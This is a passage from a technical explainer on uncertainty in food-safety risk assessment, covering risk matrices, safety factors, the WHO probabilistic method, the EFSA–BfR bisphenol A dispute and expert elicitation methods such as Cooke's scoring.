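A lower level is sometimes enough. If removing a hazard costs almost nothing, level 0 may be enough to justify doing so. Level 1 is enough if even the worst case is harmless. It is much less useful when the worst case is bad, because it gives no probability for that case and someone can usually imagine a worse one. A best estimate can instead make a risk look too small, since 3% of the TDI sounds reassuring even if a few children are taking in far more. *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, a Lund University dissertation that compares methods on a simplified ammonia store, also relates the level of treatment to the problem.

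Paté-Cornell's scheme uses probabilities only at its upper levels, after considerable work. Benford and colleagues let assessors use them much earlier. Even a team with only a few days can agree that an outcome has, say, a 10% to 33% probability. With more time, the team can split the problem into parts, give a bound for each part and combine the bounds by calculation. Full probability distributions come last. Only the largest uncertainties need to be treated separately.

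The work can stop when the answer is certain enough for the decision. If EFSA's cautious figure for children had been 20% of the TDI, and the assessors were confident that uncertainty could not raise it fivefold, refining it further would have had little value. The work can also stop when the decision-makers conclude that more certainty would cost too much and choose to manage the risk as it stands.

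### Words, scales, tables and NUSAP

EFSA's scientific opinions have mostly expressed uncertainty in words. An outside review for EFSA examined the conclusions and summaries of 219 opinions published between 2008 and early 2010, and found 1,199 expressions that the reviewers took to indicate uncertainty, of which only 66 were quantitative. The most common words for possibility or probability were "may", "potential" and "unlikely". Thirty of the opinions had a separate section analysing uncertainty.

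Describing uncertainty in words is quick, needs no training, and is the only way to explain why an uncertainty exists, but it conveys the size of the uncertainty poorly. For example, in its melamine statement, EFSA warned that some children "could potentially exceed the TDI [tolerable daily intake] by more than threefold" but gave no probability.

An ordinal scale replaces free text with ordered categories, such as low, medium and high uncertainty. The scale doesn't define the distances between categories, so "high" could be twice as uncertain as "medium" or a hundred times. In the test case, assessors rated the uncertainty in the evidence on chocolate consumption between "medium to high" and "high", and that in the overall conclusion "medium to high". Having to agree on a category is useful because it makes experts explain their reasons. But the definition of "medium to high" listed causes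 of uncertainty, namely incomplete data, few references and differing conclusions, which don't show how far the answer might be wrong. For example, a substance could have only two old studies behind it and still leave little doubt about its safety if people consume a millionth of the dose that harmed animals.

In an uncertainty table, assessors list each source of uncertainty and use plus and minus signs to show how far it could raise or lower the result. The short version of the table for melamine looked like this:

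| Input or result | EFSA's value | Possible effect of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable daily intake | 0.5 mg per kg of body weight | −−− to ++ |
| Highest melamine level in milk powder | 2,563 mg per kg | −−− to + |
| Highest chocolate consumption by children | 42 grams a day | −−− to ++ |
| Intake as a share of the TDI | 269% | −−−− to ++ (below 30% to 1,300%) |

The signs in this version had numerical definitions, so the last row corresponds to a range from about a ninth of EFSA's figure to about five times it. This is much more informative than "medium to high", but the range has no probability attached. The assessors also combined the rows by judgement, and Benford and colleagues expect a calculation from the rows' ranges to be more reliable.

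A second kind of table suits yes-or-no questions. To decide whether melamine can damage human kidneys, assessors listed four lines of evidence and used one to three arrows to show how strongly each supported a yes. They gave three arrows to animal studies and one or two each to information on people, on how the chemical acts and on sick pets. They then gave a probability of 90% to 100% that the answer was yes.

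NUSAP is a more elaborate scheme whose name stands for Numeral, Unit, Spread, Assessment and Pedigree. The first three are ordinary statistics, such as an amount of chocolate in grams a day with a range around it. Pedigree concerns how scientists produced the number. Experts typically score it on four scales, often for how closely the data match the quantity wanted, how much observation supports them, how rigorous the method was and whether anyone has validated it. They use a fifth scale for the number's influence on the result. The assessment is the judgement of quality based on these scores.

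Seven assessors used NUSAP to score three melamine inputs on five-point scales, and a plot of the median scores compared the strength of the evidence for each input with its influence on the result. Chocolate consumption came out worst, with weak evidence and a strong influence, which made it the natural target for more research. A sensitivity analysis in the same set of examples ranked melamine concentration first instead. The two methods used different assumptions and measured different things, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either was wrong, but it is a reason not to set research priorities from one plot. The points on NUSAP's scales also have no fixed distance between them, so the meaning of a median across several scales is doubtful. NUSAP also ranks the uncertainties without estimating their combined effect.

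### Where matrices go wrong

A matrix is a grid that combines two ratings into a third by a fixed rule. Companies and governments use risk matrices to combine the probability of an event with its severity. Other matrices combine types of uncertainty, such as the one the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses to turn ratings of evidence and agreement into a level of confidence. For melamine, a matrix of this type combined "low to medium" evidence with "high" agreement among experts. The resulting confidence ranged from "low to medium" to "medium to high", covering the whole middle of the scale.

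In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of risk matrices and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. To see how a matrix can go wrong, suppose one has three bands of probability (below 10%, 10% to 50%, above 50%) and three of harm (under 100 people ill, 100 to 1,000, over 1,000). It rates the middle cell "medium" and the cell below it, which has the same harm but a lower probability, "low".

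Hazard A has an 11% chance of making 110 people ill and falls in the middle cell. Hazard B has a 9% chance of making 900 people ill and falls in the cell below. The matrix ranks A above B, but A causes about 12 illnesses on average (0.11 × 110) and B causes 81 (0.09 × 900). An official who followed the matrix would deal with A first, even though B's average is almost seven times as high. The matrix can also give very different hazards the same rating, a fault called range compression. The middle cell contains hazards that cause anywhere from 10 to 500 illnesses on average.

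Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, reports that a matrix can do worse than random choice when the more probable hazards are also the less severe ones, which is often the case. For example, a simpler matrix might set thresholds at a 50% probability and 500 people harmed, and rate a hazard "medium" if it exceeds one threshold and "low" if it exceeds neither. A 65% chance of harming 100 people and a 10% chance of harming 650 would both rate "medium", and each harms 65 people on average. A 40% chance of harming 350 would rate "low", but it harms 140 on average. The matrix wrongly ranks both "medium" hazards above the "low" one, whereas a coin toss would get one of the two comparisons right on average.

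Cox concluded only that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them. Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, agrees, though he objects that Cox's paper had a poor table of consequences and no proper descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions reduce disagreement between raters, but they can't fix the fault in the case of A and B, where every category already had exact numerical limits. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, reports on a review of 30 papers that presented matrices as best practice. It adds to the known faults centring bias, people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, which leaves even fewer useful categories. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing risk matrices with quantitative methods.

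EFSA's rule is less strict. Benford and colleagues recommend that assessors use qualitative ratings to inform a probability judgement, and combine the ratings by calculation, matrix or fixed rule only if they can give an explicit reason for that particular rule. The experts on the kidney question followed this advice and used no formula to convert the arrows into 90%. If two lines of evidence had come from the same animals, the experts could have discounted one of them, while a rule that added up arrows would have counted both. Some rules do have a sound basis. A conclusion that requires every step in a chain to be true cannot be more probable than the least probable step, so assessors may reasonably rate it no higher than that step.

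Qualitative methods are easiest to justify when time or evidence is short. A small group can fill in an uncertainty table in an afternoon without a statistician, then use it to decide what to work on in the time left. Critics of quantification add that a number based on thin evidence can look more precise than it is. Shortage of time is a weak reason to leave the final conclusion in words, though, since experts who have agreed on the ratings can usually agree on a rough probability range too. Shortage of evidence is a better reason. One of the melamine assessors considered the uncertainty about the TDI impossible to quantify, and nobody had details of the study behind it. In 2008, EFSA also did not know whether any child in Europe was eating such heavily contaminated chocolate, and it said so without giving a probability.

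## Safety factors and conservative assumptions

In most assessments of chemicals, the assessors take a dose from an animal study, divide it by a standard number to allow for uncertainty, and publish the result as a safe daily dose for people. They don't analyse the uncertainty, score the evidence or estimate probabilities. The method is quick and treats all products alike, but it doesn't show how many people the dose protects or how confident the assessors are in that protection.

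### The hundredfold factor

Suppose the highest dose that caused no visible harm in a study of rats was 50 mg per kg of body weight a day. Toxicologists call this the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. It serves as the point of departure, the dose from which they derive a safe level for people, and they usually divide it by an uncertainty factor of 100:

50 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.5 mg per kg a day

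Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a hundredfold safety margin for food additives in 1954, based on judgement, and international food committees soon adopted it. It later became standard to explain the margin as two factors of 10 multiplied together, one to allow for people being more sensitive than rats and the other to allow for some people being more sensitive than others.

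Toxicologists have since split each 10 in two. EFSA kept the split in a draft revision of its guidance on default values in 2026. *Draft guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (2026), a discussion paper for a British advisory committee, summarises the draft and gives these figures:

| Source of difference | Between species | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicokinetics: how the body absorbs, distributes and eliminates the chemical | 4.0 | 3.16 |
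| Toxicodynamics: how strongly the tissues react to it | 2.5 | 3.16 |
| Product | 10 | 10 |

The split lets assessors replace one part of the factor with measurements. If the same dose per kg leaves twice as much of a chemical in human blood as in rat blood, they can use 2 instead of 4.0. The total factor falls to 2 × 2.5 × 10, or 50, and the safe dose rises to 1 mg per kg. With good data on people, assessors can drop the first 10. They add factors for other gaps in the evidence. EFSA's draft recommends a further 2 when the animals received the chemical for only part of their lives, typically 90 days, which would reduce the safe dose in the example from 0.5 to 0.25 mg per kg.

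The default factor of 10 for differences between people doesn't always leave a large margin. With steady caffeine consumption, for example, the average amount in the body is proportional to caffeine's half-life, which in late pregnancy can be 4.5 times the adult average. That is more than the 3.16 allowed for toxicokinetics. The full factor of 10 would still protect these women if their tissues were no more than about twice as sensitive as average.

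The factor of 100 also doesn't correct for a poorly chosen starting dose. If a dose harms 10% of rats, a group of ten has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of containing no harmed animal, so researchers could easily mistake the dose for a harmless one. In a group of 50, the chance is 0.5%. Small studies therefore tend to produce higher NOAELs, and a company may get a higher safe dose because its evidence is weaker.

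EFSA prefers the benchmark dose for this reason. Assessors fit a curve to all the results and calculate the dose that causes an effect of a chosen size, such as a 10% fall in sperm count. They then use the lower confidence limit of that dose as the point of departure. A small or noisy study has a wider confidence interval, which lowers the limit and therefore the safe dose.

### How caution compounds

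Assessors also add caution by choosing high values for the inputs to a calculation. In the melamine assessment, EFSA multiplied the highest contamination on record by a 95th percentile of chocolate consumption. Each choice is easy to defend alone, but combining them makes the estimate more cautious than either choice suggests.

Suppose an assessor estimates exposure by multiplying three independent inputs: how much of a chemical the food contains, how much of the food people eat, and how much of the chemical they absorb. Each input is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a normal distribution, and all three have the same spread. To be careful, the assessor sets each input at its 95th percentile.

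On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition. If each of the three inputs has a standard deviation of σ, its 95th percentile lies 1.645σ above its median, so multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives an estimate 4.935σ above the median of the product. The product's standard deviation is only √3 × σ, or 1.732σ, because high values of one input often coincide with low values of another. The estimate is therefore 4.935 ÷ 1.732, or 2.85, standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.8th percentile.

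| Inputs set at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 |

The size of the overestimate depends on how widely the inputs vary. If each input's 95th percentile is three times its median, the assessor's estimate is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 times the median exposure. The actual 95th percentile of the product is 6.7 times the median, so the assessor's estimate is about four times that percentile.

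Compounding is weaker when one input dominates. If the first input has ten times the spread of each of the other two, the product is near the 97th percentile. Compounding disappears if the three inputs always rise and fall together. It also does not protect against a missing term. An assessor who sets every input at its 95th percentile but forgets that children also drink contaminated milk can still underestimate their exposure.

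Like any worst case, an estimate that combines cautious inputs is most useful when it falls below the safe dose, because assessors can then end the assessment. Officials can't use such estimates to rank two chemicals if one estimate uses two cautious inputs and the other uses five.

If a decision-maker asks for 95% protection and receives 99.8%, the assessors have made part of the decision about how cautious to be, probably by accident. And if one input describes differences between people while another describes uncertainty about a measurement, the 99.8th percentile is neither a share of the population nor a probability of being right.

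### The WHO's probabilistic method

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a method in 2014, and revised it in 2018, that keeps the familiar safety factors but replaces each fixed number with a probability distribution. Unlike the traditional safe dose, the resulting dose comes with an estimate of the share of people who would suffer an effect of a given size, and a statement of how confident the assessors are in that estimate.

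The distributions combine by less than multiplication, for the same reason that caution compounds. Take two independent lognormal factors, each with a 95th percentile three times its median. Multiplying the two high values gives 9. But both factors are unlikely to be that high at once, so the 95th percentile of their product is lower. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, and independent spreads on a logarithmic scale add as squares:

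√(1.10² + 1.10²) = 1.55, and e^1.55 = 4.7

The combined 95th percentile is thus about 4.7 times the median.

The method is easiest to follow with numbers. The ones below are illustrative, though the distributions are close to the WHO's own defaults.

1. **Choose the target.** The assessors want the dose at which no more than 1% of people would have a 10% fall in red blood cells, with 95% confidence. Traditional assessments leave all three percentages unstated.
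2. **Describe the point of departure.** The best estimate of the dose that causes this fall in rats is 100 mg per kg a day, with a lower limit of 50. The uncertainty is a factor of 2 in each direction.
3. **Allow for body size.** Small animals generally tolerate more per kg than large ones. For a rat the adjustment is about 5, which brings the estimate down to 20. Its own uncertainty is small enough to ignore here.
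4. **Allow for other differences between species.** People may be more or less sensitive than rats of human size would be. The median factor is 1, with a 95th percentile of 3.
5. **Allow for differences between people.** The factor from a typical person to the most sensitive 1% has a median of about 10 and a 95th percentile of about 43. The best estimate of the target dose is now 20 ÷ 10, or 2 mg per kg.
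6. **Combine the uncertainties.** The spreads are factors of 2, 3 and 4.3. Adding the squares of their logarithms gives a combined factor of about 7. Assessors can also use Monte Carlo simulation for this step.

The lower limit is therefore 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.28 mg per kg a day. At that dose the assessors are 95% confident that no more than 1% of people would be affected. If they had multiplied the spreads, they would have divided by 26 and arrived at 0.08.

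The traditional calculation divides the lower limit of 50 by 100, which gives 0.5 mg per kg. On the assumptions above, this dose provides about 88% confidence that no more than 1% of people would be affected. Risk managers decide whether 88% is enough, but they cannot do so if they receive only the dose. They could also accept a larger affected share if the effect is mild. Raising that share from 1% to 5% of people raises the dose with 95% confidence to about 0.76 mg per kg.

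In 2018, Weihsueh Chiu of Texas A&M University and colleagues applied the method to 608 chemicals. They collected 1,464 reference doses, the American equivalent of tolerable daily intakes, and calculated 1,522 probabilistic doses from the same animal data. The official doses were generally within a factor of ten of the lower confidence limit on the dose that would affect 1% of people. At the official dose, the upper confidence limit on the share of people affected was often several percent.

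The old factors produce doses of about the right size, which is impressive for round numbers from the 1950s. But a tenfold difference matters a lot to a company that must redesign a product, and 3% of a country of 80 million is 2.4 million people. That 3% is an upper limit, which would be reached only if everyone took in the full dose, and the effects in the database ranged from altered blood chemistry to death. Chiu and colleagues found that the largest source of uncertainty was the lack of a benchmark dose for many chemicals, followed by uncertainty about how much people differ.

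The method's default distributions come from past comparisons of chemicals, species and people, so the stated confidence is right only if the new chemical resembles the old ones. The method also takes the choice of harmful effect as given.

### EFSA's drafts of 2026

EFSA has not adopted the WHO's method as its standard. Its draft guidance on default values and uncertainty factors, which would replace guidance from 2012, keeps the factor of 100 for chemicals without specific data. The draft recommends that an international group examine the scientific basis for the factor and its parts, and that EFSA investigate probabilistic approaches.

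In the draft, default values, such as a body weight of 70 kg for adults and 12 kg for toddlers, are meant to be typical, while default uncertainty factors tend to be cautious. If assessors keep to this distinction, most of the caution stays in the factors, where readers can see it, and less compounds through the inputs.

EFSA also wants assessors to try to get missing data before they add a factor to account for it. If they can't get the data, they must justify the size of any extra factor case by case. This is sensible, because a standard factor for missing studies would be the same whether the gap was trivial or serious, but it leaves more to each panel's judgement.

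EFSA's Scientific Committee endorsed the draft for public consultation in February 2026 and expected to finish it in the summer, according to EFSA's *Scientific Committee 129th Plenary meeting* (2026). The consultation closed on 14 May. The minutes of the July meeting, EFSA's *Scientific Committee 131st Plenary meeting* (2026), do not record the draft's adoption, but they include a preliminary finding that EFSA's general guidance on uncertainty is still valid.

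The committee is also revising its advice on the margin of exposure, which EFSA uses mainly for substances that damage DNA and cause cancer. Assessors usually can't assume that any dose of such a substance is free of risk, so they divide the point of departure by people's exposure instead of setting a safe dose. If the lower limit of the dose that gives 10% of rats tumours is 2 mg per kg a day, and people take in 0.0001 mg per kg a day, the margin is 20,000.

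Under EFSA's 2005 opinion, a margin of 10,000 or more is of low concern. The 10,000 is the product of the usual factor of 100, a factor of 10 for differences in how well people's cells repair damage, and another factor of 10 because the starting dose already causes tumours. The margin does not give anyone's probability of getting cancer.

The revision is less advanced than the other draft. The committee saw only an outline in February, and the agenda in EFSA's *Scientific Committee 130th Plenary meeting* (2026) scheduled a first reading for May. In July, EFSA was still working on the text, focusing on chemicals that cause mutations.

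### Bisphenol A and the thousandfold gap

Bisphenol A (BPA) is an industrial chemical that passes into food in small amounts from some plastics and the linings of food cans. EFSA set its tolerable daily intake at 50,000 nanograms (ng) per kg of body weight in 2006 and at a temporary 4,000 ng in 2015. *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023) then lowered it to 0.2 ng. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected that figure on the day of publication, 19 April 2023. BfR's *Bisphenol A* (2023) proposes 200 ng instead.

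The highest and lowest of these official limits differ by a factor of 250,000. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, an analysis by a German scientific commission on food safety, points out that a factor this large covers much of the range between the most and least toxic chemicals. The commission considers one of the most important causes of the difference to be the difficulty of choosing suitable studies for the point of departure.

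EFSA's panel relied on a study of mice whose mothers received BPA during pregnancy and while nursing. The spleens of the young mice had a higher proportion of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell that promotes inflammation. The panel estimated a lower limit of about 530 ng per kg a day for the dose that causes this effect. It multiplied this by 0.0155 to find the human dose that would produce the same level of BPA in the blood, 8.2 ng per kg a day.

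This conversion replaced the default factor of 4.0 for toxicokinetic differences between species. The panel kept the factors of 2.5 for toxicodynamics and 10 for differences between people, and applied a further factor of 2 based on its uncertainty analysis. Dividing 8.2 by the product of these factors, 50, gives 0.164, which Lambré and colleagues rounded to 0.2. The rounding rule in EFSA's 2026 draft would have given 0.16, since it allows rounding to one significant figure only if this changes the value by less than 10%.

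The extra factor of 2 came from expert judgement about health effects other than the one on Th17 cells. The panel gave a probability of 57% to 73% that the lowest benchmark dose for those effects was below 8.2 ng, which meant that its own starting point was probably too high. Few assessments explain an additional factor so clearly, but this one only lowered the limit from about 0.3 ng to 0.2 ng.

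BfR based its calculation on two studies in which adult rats given BPA had lower sperm counts. One gave a lower limit on the benchmark dose of 26,000 ng per kg a day for a 10% effect, and the other gave a NOAEL of 50,000 ng per kg a day. BfR then used the WHO's method, with distributions for the conversion from rats to people, the length of the studies, differences between people and other uncertainties.

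The resulting intervals for the safe dose were 140 to 39,000 ng for the first study and 200 to 78,000 ng for the second. BfR averaged the two lower limits to get 170 ng and rounded that to 200 ng. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the intervals are about 2,300 and 3,900 ng. BfR's best guess was not far from EFSA's old limit of 4,000 ng, so most of the reduction to 200 ng was deliberate caution.

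The two new limits differ because of two scientific choices. The table uses BfR's first study and the median of its conversion factors for rats. Dividing BfR's converted dose by the last divisor gives its lower limit of 140 ng.

| Step | EFSA | BfR | BfR's figure compared with EFSA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | More Th17 cells in mice | Lower sperm count in rats | |
| Dose in the animals | 530 ng per kg | 26,000 ng per kg | 49 times |
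| Multiplier for the human dose | 0.0155 | 0.56 | 36 times |
| Divisor for the remaining uncertainty | 50 | About 104 | Twice as cautious |
| Dose before rounding | 0.164 ng per kg | 140 ng per kg | About 850 times |

Averaging and rounding turn the 850 into the published 1,000. EFSA's limit is lower because its panel chose an effect that appears at a much smaller dose and assumed that people retain far more BPA in the blood than mice do. The allowance for the remaining uncertainty doesn't explain the gap, since BfR's was about twice as large as EFSA's.

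The second choice, EFSA's multiplier, means that a person needs only about one sixty-fifth of a mouse's dose per kg to reach the same level in the blood. BfR reviewed 13 studies of how animals and people process BPA, found suitable data in only some of them, and calculated multipliers for mice between 0.19 and 1.56, with a median of 0.56. EFSA's multiplier is about a twelfth of the lowest of these. Chemical-specific data, which are supposed to be better than a default, led EFSA to divide the mouse dose by about 65 and BfR by about 2, whereas the default is to divide by 4.

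The dispute over the Th17 cells is mainly about what counts as harm. An increase in these cells is an intermediate endpoint, a change that may lead to disease. An apical endpoint is the disease itself, or another outcome such as infertility. EFSA's panel pointed to evidence that Th17 cells play a part in psoriasis, asthma and other inflammatory diseases, in people as well as animals. It considered the evidence as a whole sufficient to treat the increase as adverse, even though the mouse study had not shown that the animals became ill.

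BfR replied that several long studies had found no such inflammation even at very high doses of BPA. Researchers had tested for the effect on Th17 cells only in mice, using non-standardised methods. BfR also objected that EFSA had, with few exceptions, evaluated only studies from 2013 to 2018. BfR's own assessment was also incomplete, since it examined only effects on reproduction, immunity and uric acid in detail and relied on other authorities for the rest. BfR maintains that its limit of 200 ng would still protect people against a doubling of the immune markers it modelled.

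The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also disagreed with EFSA. BPA falls within EMA's concerns because it can pass into medicines from packaging and equipment. EU law requires the two agencies to publish a joint explanation of any scientific disagreement they cannot settle. In theirs, EMA (2023) accepted that the mice had more Th17 cells but wanted direct evidence from the studies themselves that the increase causes disease. It cited a large American research programme that had found no damage to the immune system at low doses. EFSA answered that the programme had not measured Th17 cells in mice, and EMA replied that the effect had not appeared in rats.

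EMA's standard is hard to meet for a chemical that nobody can ethically test on people for a lifetime, and a regulator that always waited for proof of disease would sometimes act too late. But EFSA's approach needs to allow for the possibility that an early change never leads to harm. EFSA told EMA that a specific factor for this step might be appropriate, but it had not quantified one for BPA because it lacked data and guidance. Its experts did estimate the probability of a link between Th17 cells and disease as part of the uncertainty analysis, but someone who sees only "0.2 ng" can't tell how much the limit depends on that link.

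Each agency's stated uncertainty range is far from the other's estimate of the safe dose. BfR's intervals look wider, but EFSA's limit is still 700 times lower than their lowest value, because they assume that reduced sperm count is the right effect to use. If BfR had given even a 10% probability that the Th17 increase leads to disease at EFSA's doses, a single interval for the safe dose would have had to extend much lower.

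EFSA's 2015 estimates of BPA exposure range from 100 to 900 ng per kg a day, depending on age. That is 500 to 4,500 times EFSA's new limit, and EFSA concluded that BPA in food is a health concern even after allowing for uncertainty about exposure. The same estimates are 0.5 to 4.5 times BfR's limit. BfR declined to draw a conclusion from them and asked for new measurements, because the underlying data were mostly from 2008 to 2012, exposure had probably fallen since then, and urine tests suggested that the estimates were too high.

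EFSA and EMA concluded that they could not agree, since they define harm differently and use different methods for different purposes. The European Commission still had to decide, and in December 2024 it banned BPA from most materials that touch food, based on EFSA's opinion.

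## Getting probabilities from experts

The 57% to 73% probability that EFSA's panel used in its bisphenol A assessment came from experts, who had to turn what they knew about many studies into a number. Expert knowledge elicitation is a structured procedure for doing this, and EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) describes three versions in detail. The structure matters because experts who simply state a range tend to make it too narrow.

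### Overconfidence

An expert is well calibrated if the truth falls inside their 90% intervals 90% of the time. If such an expert gives 90% intervals for twenty unrelated quantities, about two of the true values should fall outside. The chance of five or more misses is only about 4%. Anyone with twenty past answers from an expert can check their calibration by counting the misses.

The check detects gross overconfidence better than mild overconfidence. If the expert's "90%" intervals contain the truth 70% of the time, the chance of five or more misses is 76%. If they contain it 80% of the time, the chance is 37%, so most such experts would pass.

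In an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, published in 1982, business students estimated facts they did not know by giving ranges meant to have a 98% chance of containing the true value. About a third of the true values fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. When the students tried again after seeing their results, about a fifth still fell outside. Professionals also do badly. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke reviewed 33 studies in which 320 experts answered test questions from their own fields. Of these experts, 227 failed a statistical test that only about 16 should have failed if all were well calibrated. Some of them may have failed because they guessed consistently too high or too low, not because their ranges were too narrow.

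### The procedure

The steps below follow the Sheffield method, which Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. Other methods differ in the later steps but need much the same preparation.

1. Choose experts who between them cover the question. EFSA recommends no more than six to eight for a workshop, because a larger group talks for longer without adding much information. Specialists in one aspect can attend as advisers, who supply facts but give no probabilities. Everyone declares their interests.
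2. Train them for an hour or two. Many scientists have never given a probability for a fixed but unknown quantity, and those who consider such probabilities unscientific will need persuading. They practise on something like the area of the Mediterranean Sea. The elicitor, who runs the session, also asks them not to be cautious, since an expert who raises a figure to be safe adds hidden caution to the calculation.
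3. Review the evidence together. People rely too much on what they have read recently or found striking, and a joint review makes all of it equally fresh. They may discuss how good the data are but not the likely answer, because the first number anyone mentions tends to pull the others towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring.
4. Fix the extremes before the centre. Each expert writes down a lower and an upper limit, and would be extremely surprised to find the true value outside them. The group then agrees on common limits. Experts who begin with a best guess tend to anchor on it.
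5. Collect private judgements. Each expert writes down a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and then two quartiles, which divide each half into equally likely parts.
6. Reveal the answers and discuss why they differ.
7. Revise. The experts agree on what an intelligent, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, even if they still disagree among themselves. The elicitor fits a curve to the agreed values and shows the experts what it implies, so that they can correct it. If they cannot agree, the elicitor records a separate distribution for each camp.
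8. Record the evidence, the judgements and the reasons. The record lists who took part but identifies their answers only by labels such as "Expert A".

Bets can help experts find the right numbers in step 5. If an expert gives a median of 200, they should be equally happy to bet on a true value above 200 or below it. For a 5th percentile, the elicitor can offer a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays if the true value is below the expert's figure, and the other pays if the expert draws the only red ball from a bag of 20, which has a 5% chance. An expert who prefers the red ball bet has set the figure too low.

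### An example with four experts

EFSA illustrates the Sheffield method with an invented case. A food shipment enters the EU with 100 bacteria per gram, and the experts must judge how many there will be after one randomly chosen journey to the buyer. Their lower limits ranged from 0 to 25 and their upper limits from 1,000 to 5,000. They agreed on 5 and 5,000, then wrote down the following values in private.

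| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Expert 2 | 100 | 350 | 2,000 |
| Expert 3 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Expert 4 | 125 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Group, after discussion | 100 | 275 | 950 |
| Final curve | 110 | 310 | 900 |

In the discussion, Expert 1 realised that most journeys do not take place under controlled conditions and that 200 was too low. An adviser persuaded Experts 2 and 4 that levels of 1,500 or 2,000 would occur in fewer than a quarter of journeys. The group agreed on a median of 275, but the first fitted curve seemed to understate the risk of high contamination, so they raised the median to 330. The new curve gave a 10% probability of more than 2,330 bacteria per gram.

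The average of the four private medians is about 288, so the discussion hardly changed the central estimate. It was more useful for exposing Expert 1's mistake, which averaging would have left in the result. The final curve is also worth rechecking, because it gives nearly 4% probability to values above 5,000, which the experts had said would be very surprising.

### Four protocols

Protocols differ mainly in how much they let experts influence one another. In Cooke's classical model, the experts discuss the problem and the meaning of the questions, but not their answers. An elicitor then interviews them separately. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every quantity, including the answers to 10 to 20 test questions from their field. The analysts know the answers to these "seed questions" and use them to weight each expert's estimates. For example, *Anticipated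 impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used seed questions about past changes in food prices to weight estimates of future ones.

The Delphi method uses questionnaires, usually in two or three rounds of five to ten weeks each. After each round, the organisers send the experts an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior colleague to sway the rest. EFSA cites studies suggesting that accuracy tends to improve over the rounds because less knowledgeable participants change their answers more, though many of these studies used students and short-term forecasts.

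IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts investigate the question and give private first answers, then see everyone's answers without names and discuss them. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these by calculation. As in a Sheffield workshop, experts can correct misunderstandings, but with IDEA they don't have to agree on one answer.

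| Protocol | Contact between experts | Final distribution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | Open discussion after private answers | The group agrees on it | Depends on a skilled elicitor to stop anyone dominating |
| Cooke | They discuss the problem but not their answers | Average weighted by performance on seeds | Good seed questions are hard to write |
| Delphi | Anonymous written feedback | Usually an equal-weight average | Some experts drop out or answer carelessly |
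| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | Average, with equal or performance weights | Experts must answer everything twice |

In 2014, EFSA found no published evidence on how well the Sheffield method performs, partly because the method has no seed questions to check the results against. Cooke's method has a long but disputed record.

### How Cooke's method scores experts

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the true value has a 5% chance of falling in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Over N seed questions, analysts find the share of true values in each bin, s, compare it with the expected share, p, and calculate:

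T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s ÷ p)

If the shares match exactly, T is zero. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least as large as the one observed by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table gives results for twenty seeds.

| True values in each bin, lowest to highest | Misses of the 90% interval | Calibration score |
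|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 1, 15, 3, 1 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 | 0.006 |

An expert with no misses gets a lower score than one with two, because intervals that always contain the truth are too wide. The fourth expert would pass if only misses were counted, but usually guesses too high, since 16 of the 20 true values fall below the expert's median estimates.

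An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke also scores information. For each seed, analysts set a range that covers all the experts' percentiles and the true value, then extend it by 10% at each end. The information score for the seed is the sum of p × ln(p ÷ r) over the four bins, where r is the share of the extended range that a bin occupies. The expert's overall information score is the average over all the seeds.

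Suppose the range is 0 to 100. Expert A gives 20, 50 and 80 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and has an information score of 0.23. Expert B gives 35, 50 and 65, an interval half as wide, and has a score of 0.79. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If each expert's intervals cover the same share of the range on every question, and A has the results in the first row of the table and B those in the last, A receives 98% of the weight. Analysts may also drop every expert whose calibration score is below a minimum, which they choose so that the combined distribution scores best on the seed questions.

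A few answers can change the weights a lot. If B had six misses in the twenty questions instead of eight, as in the third row, B's weight would rise from 2% to 27%.

### Whether performance weights help

Cooke's method looks best when analysts test it on the same questions they used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Louis Goossens of 45 studies, in which performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 and also beat the best expert in 27. But Cooke and Goossens scored the results with the method's own measure, and they reused the seed questions that had set the weights, on which the method should do well.

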